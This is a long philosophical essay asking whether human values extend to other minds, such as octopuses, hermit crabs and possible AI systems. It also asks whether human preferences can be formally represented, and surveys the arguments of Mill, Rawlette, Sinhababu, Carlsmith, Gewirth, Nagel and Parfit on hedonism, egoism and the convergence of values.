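# Whether human values extend to other minds and whether human preferences can be formally represented

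## What is being asked about human values and other minds?

Human values are the things people care about and the things that are good for them, such as comfort, friendship, fairness and their children's prospects. Philosophers have long disputed how far these values extend beyond humans. Pain may be bad in any mind that can feel it, and any intelligent creature might come to value knowledge, or both claims may hold only for humans. Economists and decision theorists have studied how to write down what a person wants precisely enough to calculate with. The usual forms are a ranking of options from best to worst; a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options; and a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of a course of action and scores the whole by adding the numbers up.

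The two problems can be studied separately, but both arise when somebody has to weigh different minds against each other. An official choosing between a rule that spares lobsters from being boiled alive and one that protects fishermen's jobs needs a view about what lobsters experience and a way to compare it with what fishermen experience, which is itself a hard problem.

### Valued, good for someone, good

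Suppose somebody says that health has value. They might mean that people value health, which is a claim about psychology that a survey could check. They might mean that health makes a person's life go better, which is a claim about welfare. Or they might mean that health is a good thing for the world to contain, whoever has it and whatever anyone thinks about it.

For ordinary people and ordinary goods, all three claims tend to be true together, so it is easy to mistake one for another. But one can be true while another is false. A smoker wants the next cigarette though it is bad for him, and a toddler does not want the vaccination that is good for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the gap between "good for" and "good" with a villain in good health. His health is good for him, but one can still hold that his being healthy is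 a bad thing, given what he does with it.

One proposal for closing the gap is to define the good as what people want. According to the same encyclopedia entry, G. E. Moore considered a refined version in 1903, on which the good is whatever people desire to desire. He replied that a person can agree that something fits this description and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Philosophers disagree about how much that argument proves. Franz Brentano, A. C. Ewing and others preferred to say that a thing is good for its own sake if it is fitting to value it for its own sake. This ties goodness to attitudes, but only to fitting ones, and a mind may value things that do not deserve it. On either view, finding that every known animal seeks some thing would show that they value it but would not settle whether it is good.

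People want some things for what they lead to and others for their own sake. Helping a stranger may be good because it meets her needs, and meeting her needs may be good because it pleases her. At some point these reasons end at something whose goodness does not come from anything further. Philosophers call this kind of value final value. Many also call it intrinsic value, but Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, discuss a reason to keep the terms apart, which is that "intrinsic" suggests a value that depends only on a thing's internal properties. Someone may treasure a letter from a dead parent for its own sake, with no use in mind, because of its history, which is not in the paper or the ink. Questions about other minds mostly concern final value, since nobody expects what is useful to humans, such as money, to be useful to an octopus.

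### Two questions about an octopus

Extrapolation across minds means using what one mind values, or what is good in it, to infer what another mind values or what is good in that one. Someone who does this may be asking whether the other mind's welfare matters in the way a person's does, or whether that mind shares human values. The answers can differ, since an octopus's pain could matter in the way a person's does even if the octopus didn't share human values.

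The best-known experiment is from Crook (2021), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus*. Crook tested which of two patterned chambers each octopus preferred, then injected acetic acid into one of its arms and confined it in that chamber. Some of the octopuses later received an injection of lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and then spent time in the other chamber. When they could choose again, the octopuses avoided the chamber where they had been confined after the acid injection, and those given lidocaine preferred the chamber where they had felt its effects. Octopuses injected with harmless saline instead of acid did not change their preference, with or without lidocaine.

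The groups were small, with seven or eight animals each, and Schnell, Browning and colleagues point out in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* that no group got acid, then saline, then the same twenty minutes in the second chamber. Without that comparison, the experiment can't rule out that octopuses that ended up in the second chamber were just avoiding the first. They therefore have only medium confidence that octopuses value pain relief, which is one of eight criteria in their review. (Others are receptors that respond to damage, brain regions that combine information from several senses, and tending a wound.) In the published version, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), they conclude with high or very high confidence that octopuses meet six of the eight criteria.

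*Designing Brains for Pain* disputes the conclusion that octopuses feel pain, citing experiments in which researchers removed parts of the octopus brain. Octopuses without the inferior frontal system still make their escape swim, and they still learn from electric shocks paired with things they see, a kind of learning that depends on different lobes. If pain lies behind all this behaviour, it must arise separately in several regions, which the paper considers unlikely given the known circuitry. This is a serious objection, but it depends on a theory of what circuitry pain requires, and there is no agreed theory that applies across species. The British Parliament recognised octopuses and their relatives, along with crabs and lobsters, as sentient in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, although the evidence is still disputed, as *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving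 cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* acknowledges.

If the octopus does suffer, the acid is bad for it, and most people would see that as a reason not to inject it. But almost nothing follows about whether the octopus shares human values. It would rather not be in that chamber, but the experiment cannot show whether it cares about fairness, company or truth, and one may doubt that it does. Conversely, a program could conceivably rank paintings exactly as a good critic would and feel nothing, in which case switching it off would harm nobody.

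The two questions are related, but an answer to one is at most evidence about the other. A creature whose feelings work like human feelings probably shares at least the human dislike of injury, and people seem to care more readily about creatures whose aims they can recognise.

### How anyone knows about another mind

An octopus cannot report what the acid felt like, but the same difficulty arises between people. Each person knows many of their own feelings directly and other people's only through what they say and do. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. Better instruments would not remove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes A. J. Ayer's remark that "telepathy is no better than the telephone", because anyone who came to have another person's experience would then be having an experience of their own.

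The traditional reply is the argument from analogy, which John Stuart Mill put forward in 1865. Mill gave two reasons to conclude that other people have feelings. They have bodies like his, and he knew that in his own case the body came before the feelings. They also behave in the ways his own feelings caused him to behave. Critics have objected that nobody could check this conclusion, and that one case is a weak basis for a generalisation about billions of people. Norman Malcolm, following Wittgenstein, went further and denied that anyone learns what pain is from their own case. Alec Hyslop, who defends the argument, says in effect that one case is enough if like causes have like effects. If a physical state causes pain in one body, the same state should cause pain in another. He warns against inferring like feelings from like behaviour, because the same behaviour can have different causes.

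Robert Pargetter and others would rather drop the analogy and treat minds as scientists treat electrons, as unobserved things that best explain what people observe. This approach has the advantage that it might apply to species that behave nothing like humans. Andrew Melnyk objects that behaviour alone is too little evidence and that the explanation gets its appeal from what each person already knows from their own case, which would mean that the approach still relies on the analogy.

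Hyslop's version makes it fairly clear why the argument weakens with distance from humans. The physical causes are nearly the same in two people, but much less alike in a person and an octopus. *Cephalopod Cognition and Sentience* (Birch, Morse and Schnell, 2025) puts their last common ancestor more than 560 million years ago, and much of the octopus's nervous processing happens in its arms. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from octopus tissue with the central brain removed, in which nerve signals from an acid-injected arm continued for more than half an hour until lidocaine silenced them. Even long-lasting signals of damage therefore do not require a brain that feels anything.

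The argument then has to rely more on behaviour, which is the direction Hyslop warned about. Elwood (2025), in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, notes that some early studies of invertebrates used circular reasoning, calling a stimulus painful and then citing the animal's response as evidence of pain. He also reports C. M. Sherwin's 2001 point that it is illogical to accept the argument from analogy for vertebrates and refuse it for invertebrates. Sherwin seems right that the form of argument is the same, but it may not be equally strong in both cases, since its strength depends on how alike the two creatures being compared are.

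The analogy with humans is harder to apply to artificial minds, which mostly lack similar bodies and whose behaviour is suspect as evidence. Animal researchers look for markers, features that accompany conscious pain in humans, but *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) judges the animal version of this method poorly suited to AI systems. Language models raise a further problem, which *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) calls gaming the test. Susan Schneider had proposed testing machines for consciousness by seeing how readily they grasp ideas such as reincarnation and out-of-body experience in conversation. She limited the test to systems without access to material about consciousness, but a language model has usually been trained on a great deal of it. A feeling is the likely cause when a person says "that hurts", whereas a program that has learned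 from millions of such sentences might produce another one because of that training.

This reasoning can also lower confidence about animals. If an artificial system could carry out a mechanism without independent evidence of experience, Sinmez and colleagues do not count that mechanism as sufficient evidence of feeling in an animal either. But a weak analogy is a reason for uncertainty and does not show that the animal feels nothing. The nautilus, a shelled relative of the octopus, meets only one of the eight criteria with high confidence, which Schnell and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of research on it.

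### Writing down what someone wants

A preference is wanting one option more than another, or being disposed to choose it. An observer can sometimes establish that a creature has a preference without settling whether it feels anything. Elwood describes experiments in which hermit crabs lived in shells that could give them electric shocks. Crabs in good shells and crabs in poor ones first flinched at the same voltage, which suggests that flinching is a reflex. But crabs in poor shells abandoned them at a lower voltage. In a later experiment, fewer crabs left when the water smelled of a predator. The decision to leave therefore depends on the shock, the quality of the shell and the danger outside.

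A typical crab's preferences at a moderate voltage could be written as a ranking: a good shell with shocks, then no shell, then a poor shell with shocks. This ranking is a small formal representation, a mathematical object whose structure mirrors the preferences, and it is accurate whether or not the shocks hurt the crab. Larger representations cover gambles and whole courses of action, and representation theorems state when numbers can replace the ranking.

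People represent preferences formally for different purposes, and a representation can serve one purpose well and another badly. For example, a woman might say she would rather run before work than sleep in, yet sleep in four mornings out of five. A list that ranks sleeping in above running predicts what she does most mornings, but the opposite list is better for advising her by her own standards. If a machine that controls her alarm and bedroom lights followed that second list, it would get her out of bed even when she had a high fever, because nobody wrote an exception for fever into the list. A friend with the same list would make that exception without thinking about it.

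A formal representation of human preferences can be used to describe what people want, to prescribe how they should choose, or to instruct a machine, and each use has a different standard of success. If people regularly break the rules of a theory of choice, that counts against the theory as a description, but it may still be good advice. A theory that gives good advice may still be unsafe to use for instructing a machine. So a claim that human preferences can or cannot be formally represented is incomplete until we know what the representation is for.

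Whether human preferences can be formally represented bears on whether human values extend to other minds, because the more abstract a description of value is, the more minds it fits and the less it reveals about what any of them cares for. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good in themselves, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes life, health, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and good reputation. The list conveys a fair amount about what people care for, but after life and health it fits a hermit crab badly. "Seeks some things for their own sake" fits many more minds but doesn't specify what those things are. "Ranks its options" fits a saint, a torturer, a hermit crab and perhaps a chess program, and someone who knew only that about a mind could not guess whether it would help a drowning child.

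## If something is good in my own experience, is it good in every mind?

Most arguments from value in one mind to value in all minds begin from either experience or action. Hedonists, who think that only pleasure has final value, begin from experience. Anyone who has had a toothache knows that it was bad, and other minds have toothaches or something like them. Alan Gewirth and Thomas Nagel begin from action. Anyone who acts on purpose treats some things as worth having, and consistency may then require granting something to others. Both kinds of argument face most of their difficulty in getting from "good for me" to "good".

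### From each person's happiness to everyone's

The classic attempt comes from John Stuart Mill, who also put forward the argument from analogy for other minds. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill concedes that nobody can prove a claim about ultimate ends in the ordinary sense, but he offers considerations that might lead a reasonable person to accept one. He argues that just as the only evidence that a thing is visible is that people see it, the only evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it. Each person desires their own happiness, so he concludes that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to all persons taken together. Mill adds that people want nothing except as a means to happiness or a part of it, which is supposed to rule out other goods.

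G. E. Moore objected that "visible" means able to be seen, whereas "desirable" means worthy of desire. Mill can fairly answer that he offered desire as evidence of worth, not as its definition. His step from each person's happiness to the general happiness is harder to defend. Every parent in a town may love their own child without any of them loving all the children. Similarly, Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that if each person desires only their own share of the general happiness, nobody desires the whole.

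In a letter of 1868, Mill said he meant that, since A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, the sum of them must be a good. He had not meant that each person's happiness is a good to everybody else. The letter's reasoning is much better, but it adds the premise that A's happiness is simply a good, while the published proof supports at most the claim that it is a good *to A*.

Everyone's mother tongue is easy for the person who grew up speaking it, but it doesn't follow that all those languages taken together are easy. Mill's step from each person's good to the good of everyone together works if goodness adds up the way weight does, but not if it is relative to each person, as ease is.

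### Goodness as something felt

A hedonist can try to show that goodness is like weight by finding it in experience itself. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023), asks readers to imagine a scientist listing every quality of human experience. After colours, sounds and smells, the scientist comes to two qualities that she can describe only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette concludes that these qualities are both facts about the world and standards for it. On her view, being intrinsically good, in the strict sense of "intrinsic", is just having that good feeling. A creature that never felt pleasure or pain might still chase some things and flee others, but it would have no idea what it means for something to justify the chase. In the 80,000 Hours interview *why pleasure and pain are the only things that intrinsically matter* (2022), she calls the feeling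 "ought-to-be-ness".

On this view, the quality is intrinsically good in any mind where it occurs, including a pig's if pigs have it. Rawlette accepts that a very happy pig may have a more intrinsically valuable life than a barely happy human.

Philosophers disagree about whether badness is a felt quality of pain. Sharon Street and Christine Korsgaard think that the badness of pain depends on the sufferer's attitude to it, such as the urge to fight it. Rawlette points to patients on morphine, or with certain brain lesions, who still feel the burning or stabbing but no longer feel it as bad. Street could reply that these patients have only lost the urge to fight the sensation. Against this, Rawlette notes that people sometimes pull away by reflex without feeling pain, and that newborn babies apparently feel pain though they can't plan to avoid it. She also describes how Paul Brand, a doctor,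 gave leprosy patients gloves and socks with pressure sensors to warn them when they were injuring their numb hands and feet. The patients ignored the warnings. Brand's team then tried a system that caused real pain in a part of the body that could still feel it, and the patients switched it off.

This makes it fairly plausible that the badness of pain is itself felt, though a combination of sensation and urge could also explain much of the evidence. But Brand's patients show only how pain motivates the person who has it, which nobody disputes.

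Rawlette's claim about meaning looks weaker. Moore's objection to defining the good by people's desires applies here too, since one can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good. Rawlette replies that the question sounds open only because "good" can also mean useful, or good all things considered. Once we specify intrinsic goodness, she thinks, the question closes, because someone who called pleasant feelings intrinsically bad in every way would seem to be talking about a different feeling. That person would certainly be hard to understand. But someone who said that torturing infants for fun is fine in every way would be just as hard to understand, and most philosophers would call that claim false without calling it a contradiction. Many people also deny that a torturer's enjoyment has any goodness at all, and they don't seem confused about what enjoyment is. (Rawlette holds that the enjoyment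 is intrinsically good and that the harm done by such a character swamps it.)

### Can introspection detect goodness?

Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2023), reaches the same conclusion without a definition. His reliability argument has three premises:

- R1. A process is as reliable as its beliefs are likely to be true.
- R2. Looking inward at what experience is like reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good.
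- R3. No other process is independently reliable at producing moral beliefs.

Therefore, probably, pleasure is the only good thing.

R1 explains what reliability is. If a process produces 1,000 beliefs and 954 are true, someone who knows nothing else about one of those beliefs should give it a probability of 95.4 per cent. R3 is meant to exclude goods other than pleasure, and Sinhababu defends it by pointing to moral disagreement. Whole societies have thought genocide right. Sinhababu's *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (2024) adds the scene in the *Odyssey* where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women, which the poem presents as a detail of a happy ending. When people disagree this much about objective matters, many must be wrong, so whatever produces most moral beliefs is unreliable. Evolution is another reason for doubt, since natural selection favours moral beliefs that help people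 survive and reproduce, whether or not they are true. Sinhababu thinks introspection escapes this doubt because selection made it accurate, since a creature needs to know what it is experiencing.

The inference from one's own experience to other minds is part of the case for R2. Someone who attends to a sound notices that it has volume, and should expect other people's sounds to have volume too. Sinhababu argues that, in the same way, someone who attends to their own pleasure notices that it is good, and should expect anyone's pleasure to be good. If another mind has exactly the same experience, that experience has the same intrinsic properties. It may be hard to find out which animals feel pleasure, but any pleasure they feel is good.

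A reader could accept all that and still reject R3. Pleasure would then be good in every mind, but other things might be too. R3 does look vulnerable. Sinhababu says that when people believe sexual pleasure is bad, guilt or disgust has overpowered what they learn from introspection. But someone who trusts moral intuitions about fairness could explain disagreement in the same way, by blaming greed or bad upbringing. Sinhababu answers that introspection, unlike intuition, has a record of success outside morality. He compares it to Galileo's telescope, which Galileo was entitled to trust about Jupiter's moons because it had accurately shown distant things on Earth.

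The comparison depends on the assumption that introspection could detect goodness. Joe Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), denies that hedonists have shown this. He grants for the sake of argument that people have unusually direct access to their own experience and that pleasure has a distinctive feel. Through this access they learn that pleasure feels good, but a nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters, can accept all of this and still ask why anyone should promote pleasure.

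If goodness is something over and above the natural world, Carlsmith points out, a person's inner life would be the same even if goodness belonged to eating bricks or did not exist. Sinhababu likens noticing that pleasure is good to noticing that lemon yellow is bright, but goodness of this kind is not part of how anything feels in the way that brightness is part of how yellow looks. If goodness is instead identical to pleasure, anyone who feels pleasure experiences goodness, but they cannot learn by looking inward that the two are identical.

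Carlsmith illustrates this with a story about Phoebe, a physicist who has refused in writing to enter a machine that would give her a more pleasant but illusory life. A neighbour drugs her and puts her in it anyway. Wendell sees this happen and judges that it is wrong. He also judges that the pleasure of his own hot bath is good. A hedonist tells him to keep the judgement about the bath and drop the one about Phoebe, because Wendell feels the bath directly. When Wendell asks why that matters, the hedonist has to add that goodness just is pleasantness, which may be true but isn't something Wendell feels in the bath.

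Sinhababu concedes much of this. He writes that if goodness and pleasure are identical in the way that water and H2O are, a person can know that one is present without being in a position to know that the other is. He recommends introspecting to find out whether pleasure is good, and reports that when he occasionally doubts it, he eats or drinks something tasty and becomes convinced again. This is not very good evidence, because Carlsmith accepts that people find the goodness of pleasure compelling. He doubts that the conviction comes from a better source than Wendell's conviction about Phoebe.

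Hedonists can reply that introspection reveals more than Carlsmith allows, and that a person in pain is directly aware of a demand that the pain should stop. Carlsmith thinks this is the best reply for anyone who places goodness outside the natural world. But goodness would then have to affect what people believe, which plausibly has consequences for what moral views aliens would hold. He also compares goodness to consciousness, which on some views also lies outside the physical causes of what people say. On those views it is mysterious how anyone could know about consciousness, yet almost nobody stops believing they are conscious. Perhaps the same solution explains how people know about both goodness and consciousness. But mathematical knowledge raises a similar puzzle, so the solution would probably not be limited to feelings, and Wendell could claim the same kind of knowledge about Phoebe's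 freedom.

This removes the special guarantee that hedonists claimed for the belief that a stranger's pain is bad. The belief is no less likely to be true, and it still has the support that other moral beliefs have.

### How every possible mind should feel

Sinhababu has a further reply, which is to argue directly that goodness and pleasure are identical. Sinhababu's *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal* (2022) gives the longer version of this universality argument:

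- U1. A thing is good if and only if it should please every possible moral perceiver.
- U2. A thing should please a given mind if and only if it makes that mind's pleasure accurate.
- U3. The only thing that makes the pleasure of every such mind accurate is pleasure.

Therefore goodness is pleasure.

A moral perceiver is any being that has feelings such as hope or guilt and takes them to be about something objective. Sinhababu includes hobbits and Princess Leia. According to U1, there is a way all these beings should feel, even if they like different things. U2 explains this "should" in terms of whether an experience matches the world. Someone who sees a trapezoid as a triangle isn't seeing as they should, and someone delighted by a famine isn't feeling as they should. According to U3, an experience matches its object by resembling it, just as a picture is accurate to the extent that it looks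 like its subject and empathy is accurate when the two people feel the same. Hope is pleasant, so it is accurate about pleasant things.

Sinhababu supports the link between feeling and moral judgement by citing experiments in which people judged actions more harshly in a smelly room or when the questionnaire was annoying to read. The evidence on smells and other sources of disgust is weaker than he suggests. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled the studies of disgust and found a small effect that vanished once they corrected for publication bias. But U2 could still be true even if these experiments are set aside, since feelings plainly influence moral views in other ways.

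U3 is much harder to accept. Fear also seems to be about the world, and a person's fear of a lion is accurate if the lion is dangerous, whether or not the lion is afraid. It is unclear why hope should have to resemble its object to be accurate when fear doesn't. Sinhababu answers that nothing else in the natural world could make the feelings of all possible minds accurate about the same thing. That may be so, but it helps only if there is a standard for the feelings of all possible minds, which is the question at issue. He accepts that one can coherently deny that there is. His argument therefore supports only the conditional claim that if the natural world contains a universal standard for feelings, that standard is probably pleasure.

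Even the unconditional version would establish less than hedonists usually want. Sinhababu denies that nature contains reasons for action that bind everyone. So a woman might accept all three premises, sincerely hope that a stranger's pain ends, and still walk past him. Perhaps everyone should feel bad about what she did, but the argument gives her no reason to stop unless she already wants something that stopping would achieve. Carlsmith asked how "this feels good" could yield "this is to be promoted", and Sinhababu argues only that it yields "this is to be hoped for".

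### What one agent must grant another

Gewirth's argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) is about action from the start, and it needs no felt quality of goodness. He asks what any agent, meaning anyone who acts for a purpose, must accept on pain of contradiction. The agent reasons as follows:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good enough to act for.
2. I cannot pursue any purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
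3. I must therefore hold that others ought not to take them from me, which is to claim a right to them.
4. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent with purposes therefore has it too.

Gewirth defines freedom as control over one's own behaviour, and well-being as the conditions that successful action requires, such as life and health. The agent's purposes can be bad, since a bank robber needs freedom as much as a nurse does. Every line of the argument describes what the agent must think from their own point of view, and Gewirth doesn't claim at the outset that freedom is good without qualification. He therefore seems to begin with what an egoist would admit.

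The last two lines hold up well if the third does. If the agent bases the right on something narrower, such as being clever, he must say that he would have no right to his freedom if he were stupid. But he would still need freedom for everything he did, so by the reasoning of the third line he would still have to claim a right to it. If being an agent is enough to give him the right, it is enough to give it to every other agent.

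Bernard Williams and many others reject the third line. I need my freedom, so I want you to leave it alone and will resist if you don't, but it doesn't follow that I must think you have any reason to leave it alone. Jesse Kalin had already defended egoism in 1970 with an example from chess. A player can think her opponent ought to put her king in check while doing all she can to prevent it.

Gewirth answers that an agent who doesn't think others ought to respect his freedom must think that they may take it, which is inconsistent with thinking that he must have it. But "must" and "may" have different sources here. The chess player must protect her king because of her goal, and her opponent may attack it because the rules allow it. Gewirth could reply that someone who loses at chess can still pursue other goals, whereas an agent who loses all freedom can't pursue any. This shows how badly the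 agent needs his freedom, but even a very great need doesn't by itself give someone else a duty. Deryck Beyleveld defended the argument at book length in 1991, but it still has few adherents.

### Reasons that belong to nobody in particular

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel tried to remove the gap by arguing that the reasons people recognise are not private. A man with a burning hand has a reason to put it under cold water. We can say the reason is that this would stop *his* pain, which gives only him a reason to act, or that it would stop *someone's* pain, which gives a reason to anyone who can help. Nagel argued that only the second, impersonal statement can be right.

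Nagel's argument depends on the fact that each person is one among many equally real people. Whatever the man judges about himself as "I", he should also be able to judge about himself as "that man over there", without losing anything essential. When he judges that he has a reason to cool his hand, he accepts a justification for doing it. Nagel thought that if the reason were private, the man looking at himself from outside could only report that a certain man has a reason, without accepting that anything ought to happen. He would be treating himself as real in a way that others aren't. Nagel compared this to a person who cares about the present moment but can't see why next week should matter.

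An egoist can reply that the man loses nothing essential by viewing himself from outside. He judges that a certain man has a reason to cool a certain hand, remembers that he is that man, and acts. Similarly, a walker can read a map that marks every place alike, but she still needs to know which dot is hers before she sets off. Nicholas Sturgeon criticised Nagel's argument in 1974, and Nagel later gave up the claim that all reasons hold for everyone.

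In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel kept a more modest and more persuasive version of the claim. If someone badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, she has a reason to train, but a stranger has no particular reason to help her. Severe pain is different, because a sufferer who sets aside the fact that the pain is his finds it no less dreadful and has trouble believing that its badness depends on whose it is. So only some reasons tied to one person have impersonal counterparts, and we have to look at each kind to find out which do. The argument now rests on a judgement about the best explanation of why pain matters, rather than on a proof from consistency, and the egoist has to offer a better explanation.

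### "Good for me"

Sidgwick saw that egoism is hard to refute if the egoist states it carefully. If he says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, he has to admit that another person's equal happiness is equally good from that point of view. But if he says only that his own happiness is the ultimate end *for him*, his critics have no premise to argue from. Moore tried to block this by denying that "good for me" means anything except that a good thing is mine. That seems wrong, since a villain's health is good for him whether or not it is good.

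Sinhababu infers that your pleasure is good because mine is. An egoist can agree and add that yours is good for you. If introspection shows only that pleasure is good for whoever has it, the inference extends only that kind of goodness to other minds. Carlsmith observes in a note that hedonism could take an egoistic form.

Rawlette, who wrote her dissertation at New York University under Nagel and Street, offers three reasons against that form. The first is that when she is in pain, it seems to her that anyone who can help ought to, not just that she has a reason to end it. But this impression may be mistaken, as it is when people think their native language is easy in itself because it is easy for them. Her second reason is that the feeling of badness contains no reference to any agent or action, so it doesn't single out the sufferer as the one who should act. That is true, but for the same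 reason the feeling doesn't indicate that everyone should act.

Her remaining reason, the best of the three, concerns personal identity. She thinks the most plausible view is that a person's life is a web of connected experiences, beliefs and desires, with no further self that owns them. Ordinary egoists think they have reason to spare themselves pain next year. But on this view only memory and character connect them to that pain, and it is hard to see why these should decide which pains count. Sinhababu makes a related point about evidence. Nobody can introspect next year's pleasures any more than a neighbour's, so anyone who infers that next year's will be good is already reasoning beyond what they can feel.

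Carlsmith's note suggests that an egoist could hold that each momentary stage of a person should care only about its own pleasure. This is consistent, but it implies that nobody has a reason to go to the dentist now to avoid pain later. An egoist could instead insist that the further self exists, or that memory and character do matter in the way egoism requires, and philosophers defend both positions. Egoism can therefore still be defended, but it needs a theory of the self that egoists seldom supply. Someone who is sure that their own future pain gives them a reason now, and who thinks that Rawlette is roughly right about persons, should be fairly confident that other people's pain gives them a reason too. This seems to me the best available argument for extending value from one's own experience to other people's, though someone who doubts either premise can resist it.

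### Minds that feel and minds that act

If the hedonists' arguments are sound, they apply to every mind that feels pleasure or pain, and to no others. An octopus counts if the acid hurts it. A creature that lay still all its life would also count if it felt pleasure or pain. In Sinhababu's universality argument, only beings that take their feelings to be about something objective can feel as they should or fail to, and octopuses probably aren't such beings. But those beings should hope for pleasure wherever it occurs, so an octopus's pleasure matters even if octopuses can't hope for the pleasure of others.

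Nagel's later argument also applies to minds that feel, since it is based on what severe pain is like. His earlier argument applies only to beings that can think of themselves as one among others, though the reasons they have under it could concern the pain of any animal.

Gewirth's argument applies to minds that act for ends. An agent must be able to reflect on its purposes and make claims before it can contradict itself by denying others what it claims for itself. A hermit crab deciding whether to leave its shell to escape an electric shock presumably can't do this. But Gewirth thought that beings with only some of an agent's abilities, such animals included, have rights in proportion to how far they have those abilities.

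None of these arguments implies that the minds it applies to want the same things. Rawlette stresses that different circumstances please different creatures, and Gewirth's agents need freedom for purposes that may have nothing in common. The arguments also don't imply that one mind's pleasure counts as much as another's, which depends on whether anyone can compare the two pleasures.

The two approaches disagree most sharply about a mind that pursues goals and reflects on them but feels nothing. On Rawlette's view, nothing that happens to such a mind could be good or bad in itself, and frustrating all its plans would matter only if it affected minds that do feel. On Gewirth's view, it would have the same right to freedom as any human agent.

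## Would different minds come to share values by reflecting?

Convergence is the claim that different minds would reach the same values if they reasoned well and were fully informed. A mind that pursues goals but feels nothing might, after enough thought, come to care about fairness and the relief of pain, or it might keep goals that no human shares.

### What the minds would have to agree on

The strength of the claim that minds that reason well would come to share values depends on which minds it covers, what reasoning well involves, and how much they must agree on. The minds might be all living people, every social species that evolves intelligence, or every mind that could exist. Reasoning well might mean only correcting mistakes of fact and logic, or it might include a million years of thought. They might agree only that torture is bad, or they might agree on how to rank every possible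 future. Even people who share a value can want different outcomes. For example, two people who each want above all to survive will want incompatible things if a lifeboat has only one place left.

The convergent morality thesis is an intermediate position. It holds that a non-tiny fraction of possible minds would want roughly the same things after ideal reflection, and that humans who reflected well would want those things too. Because the thesis is about what minds would want, someone who denies objective moral facts can accept it. Its proposer gives it a probability of about 75 per cent, up from 60 per cent in a draft two years earlier, but warns that the number is not robust.

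The same author also divides up the possibilities for humans, assuming that evolution shaped morality to produce more humans and that reflection is carrying people beyond that aim:

| Outcome of ideal reflection | Probability |
|---|---|
| Each person ends up with significantly different values | 40% |
| Many humans agree, but on values peculiar to humans | 15% |
| Humans reach something that some alien minds would also reach | 45% |

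The 75 per cent is presumably higher than the 45 because the author also allows for minds that reach a shared aim by bargaining. The middle outcome, in which humans agree with each other but not with aliens, gets only 15 per cent because it would require human minds to be unusually close to each other compared with their distance from other minds. But humans have a recent common ancestry, similar brains and a long history of talking to each other. These seem like ordinary reasons to expect that outcome, so 15 per cent looks low.

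The phrase "non-tiny fraction" is also hard to interpret, because there are presumably infinitely many possible minds and no agreed way to weight them. Minds with human-like histories may be vanishingly rare among all the programs that could be written but common among the minds that are likely to evolve somewhere.

### Parfit's hope and the example of mathematics

Derek Parfit gave the best-known philosophical defence of convergence among people. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claimed that nearly everyone would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. His wider view depended on this claim. He held that some things matter whether or not anyone cares about them, and that people can recognise what matters by thinking. If careful, well-informed people still disagreed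 deeply, it would be hard to see why any of them should trust their own thinking.

Parfit took apparent counterexamples seriously. Nietzsche wrote as if suffering could be good in itself, and Parfit argued that Nietzsche was partly using different concepts and partly under distorting influences. This kind of reply risks explaining away any counterexample. It is fair to rule out drunkenness and self-interest, because we can detect them without first deciding who is right. But if the only sign that someone's upbringing distorted his view is that the view is wrong, Parfit's claim becomes true by definition.

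Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that non-religious ethics was still very young, and that nobody could yet predict whether people would come to agree about it as they do in mathematics. The comparison seems encouraging at first, because mathematicians who have never met prove the same theorems even though nobody can see or weigh a number.

Justin Clarke-Doane, in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), doubts that mathematics is such a good example of agreement. Mathematicians mostly agree about which theorems follow from which axioms, but this is agreement about logic, and moral philosophers also agree about much of what follows from utilitarianism. Mathematicians agree less about which axioms are true. Some accept strong new axioms about infinite sets that others reject, and Edward Nelson even doubted that ordinary arithmetic is consistent.

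Some mathematical disputes can also be dissolved in a way that moral disputes can't. Given a line and a point not on it, Euclidean geometry allows exactly one parallel through the point, and hyperbolic geometry allows many. Geometers don't have to choose between them, since each describes its own kind of space. But if we said that lying to a dying patient is right in one sense and wrong in another, a doctor who knew both facts would still have to decide whether to lie. Clarke-Doane concludes that practical questions stay open even when we know all the facts. If he is right, then even if aliens accepted every theorem humans have proved, that would be only weak evidence that they would agree with humans about what to do.

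### What evolution gives to social species

Shared circumstances might produce agreement where pure reasoning doesn't. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. When the same players meet repeatedly, cheating today can lose a player the other's cooperation tomorrow, so cooperating is often the better choice. A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that cooperation would be a convergent value in a world consisting only of this repeated game. Any social species has to solve such problems, whatever its bodies are like.

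Human societies fit the prediction fairly well. In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements of helping kin, returning favours, respecting property and other forms of cooperation. Almost all the judgements they found were favourable.

Minds that agree on how to cooperate can still have very different goals. A society that wanted only paperclips and one that wanted only staples would both have reason to forbid theft. The pressure to cooperate also protects mainly those who can return help or retaliate. Chickens can do neither, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Repeated games also have many stable outcomes, including some in which the strong exploit the weak for ever. So evolution gives some reason to expect aliens to have rules about promises, but much less reason to expect them to care about strangers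 who can do nothing for them.

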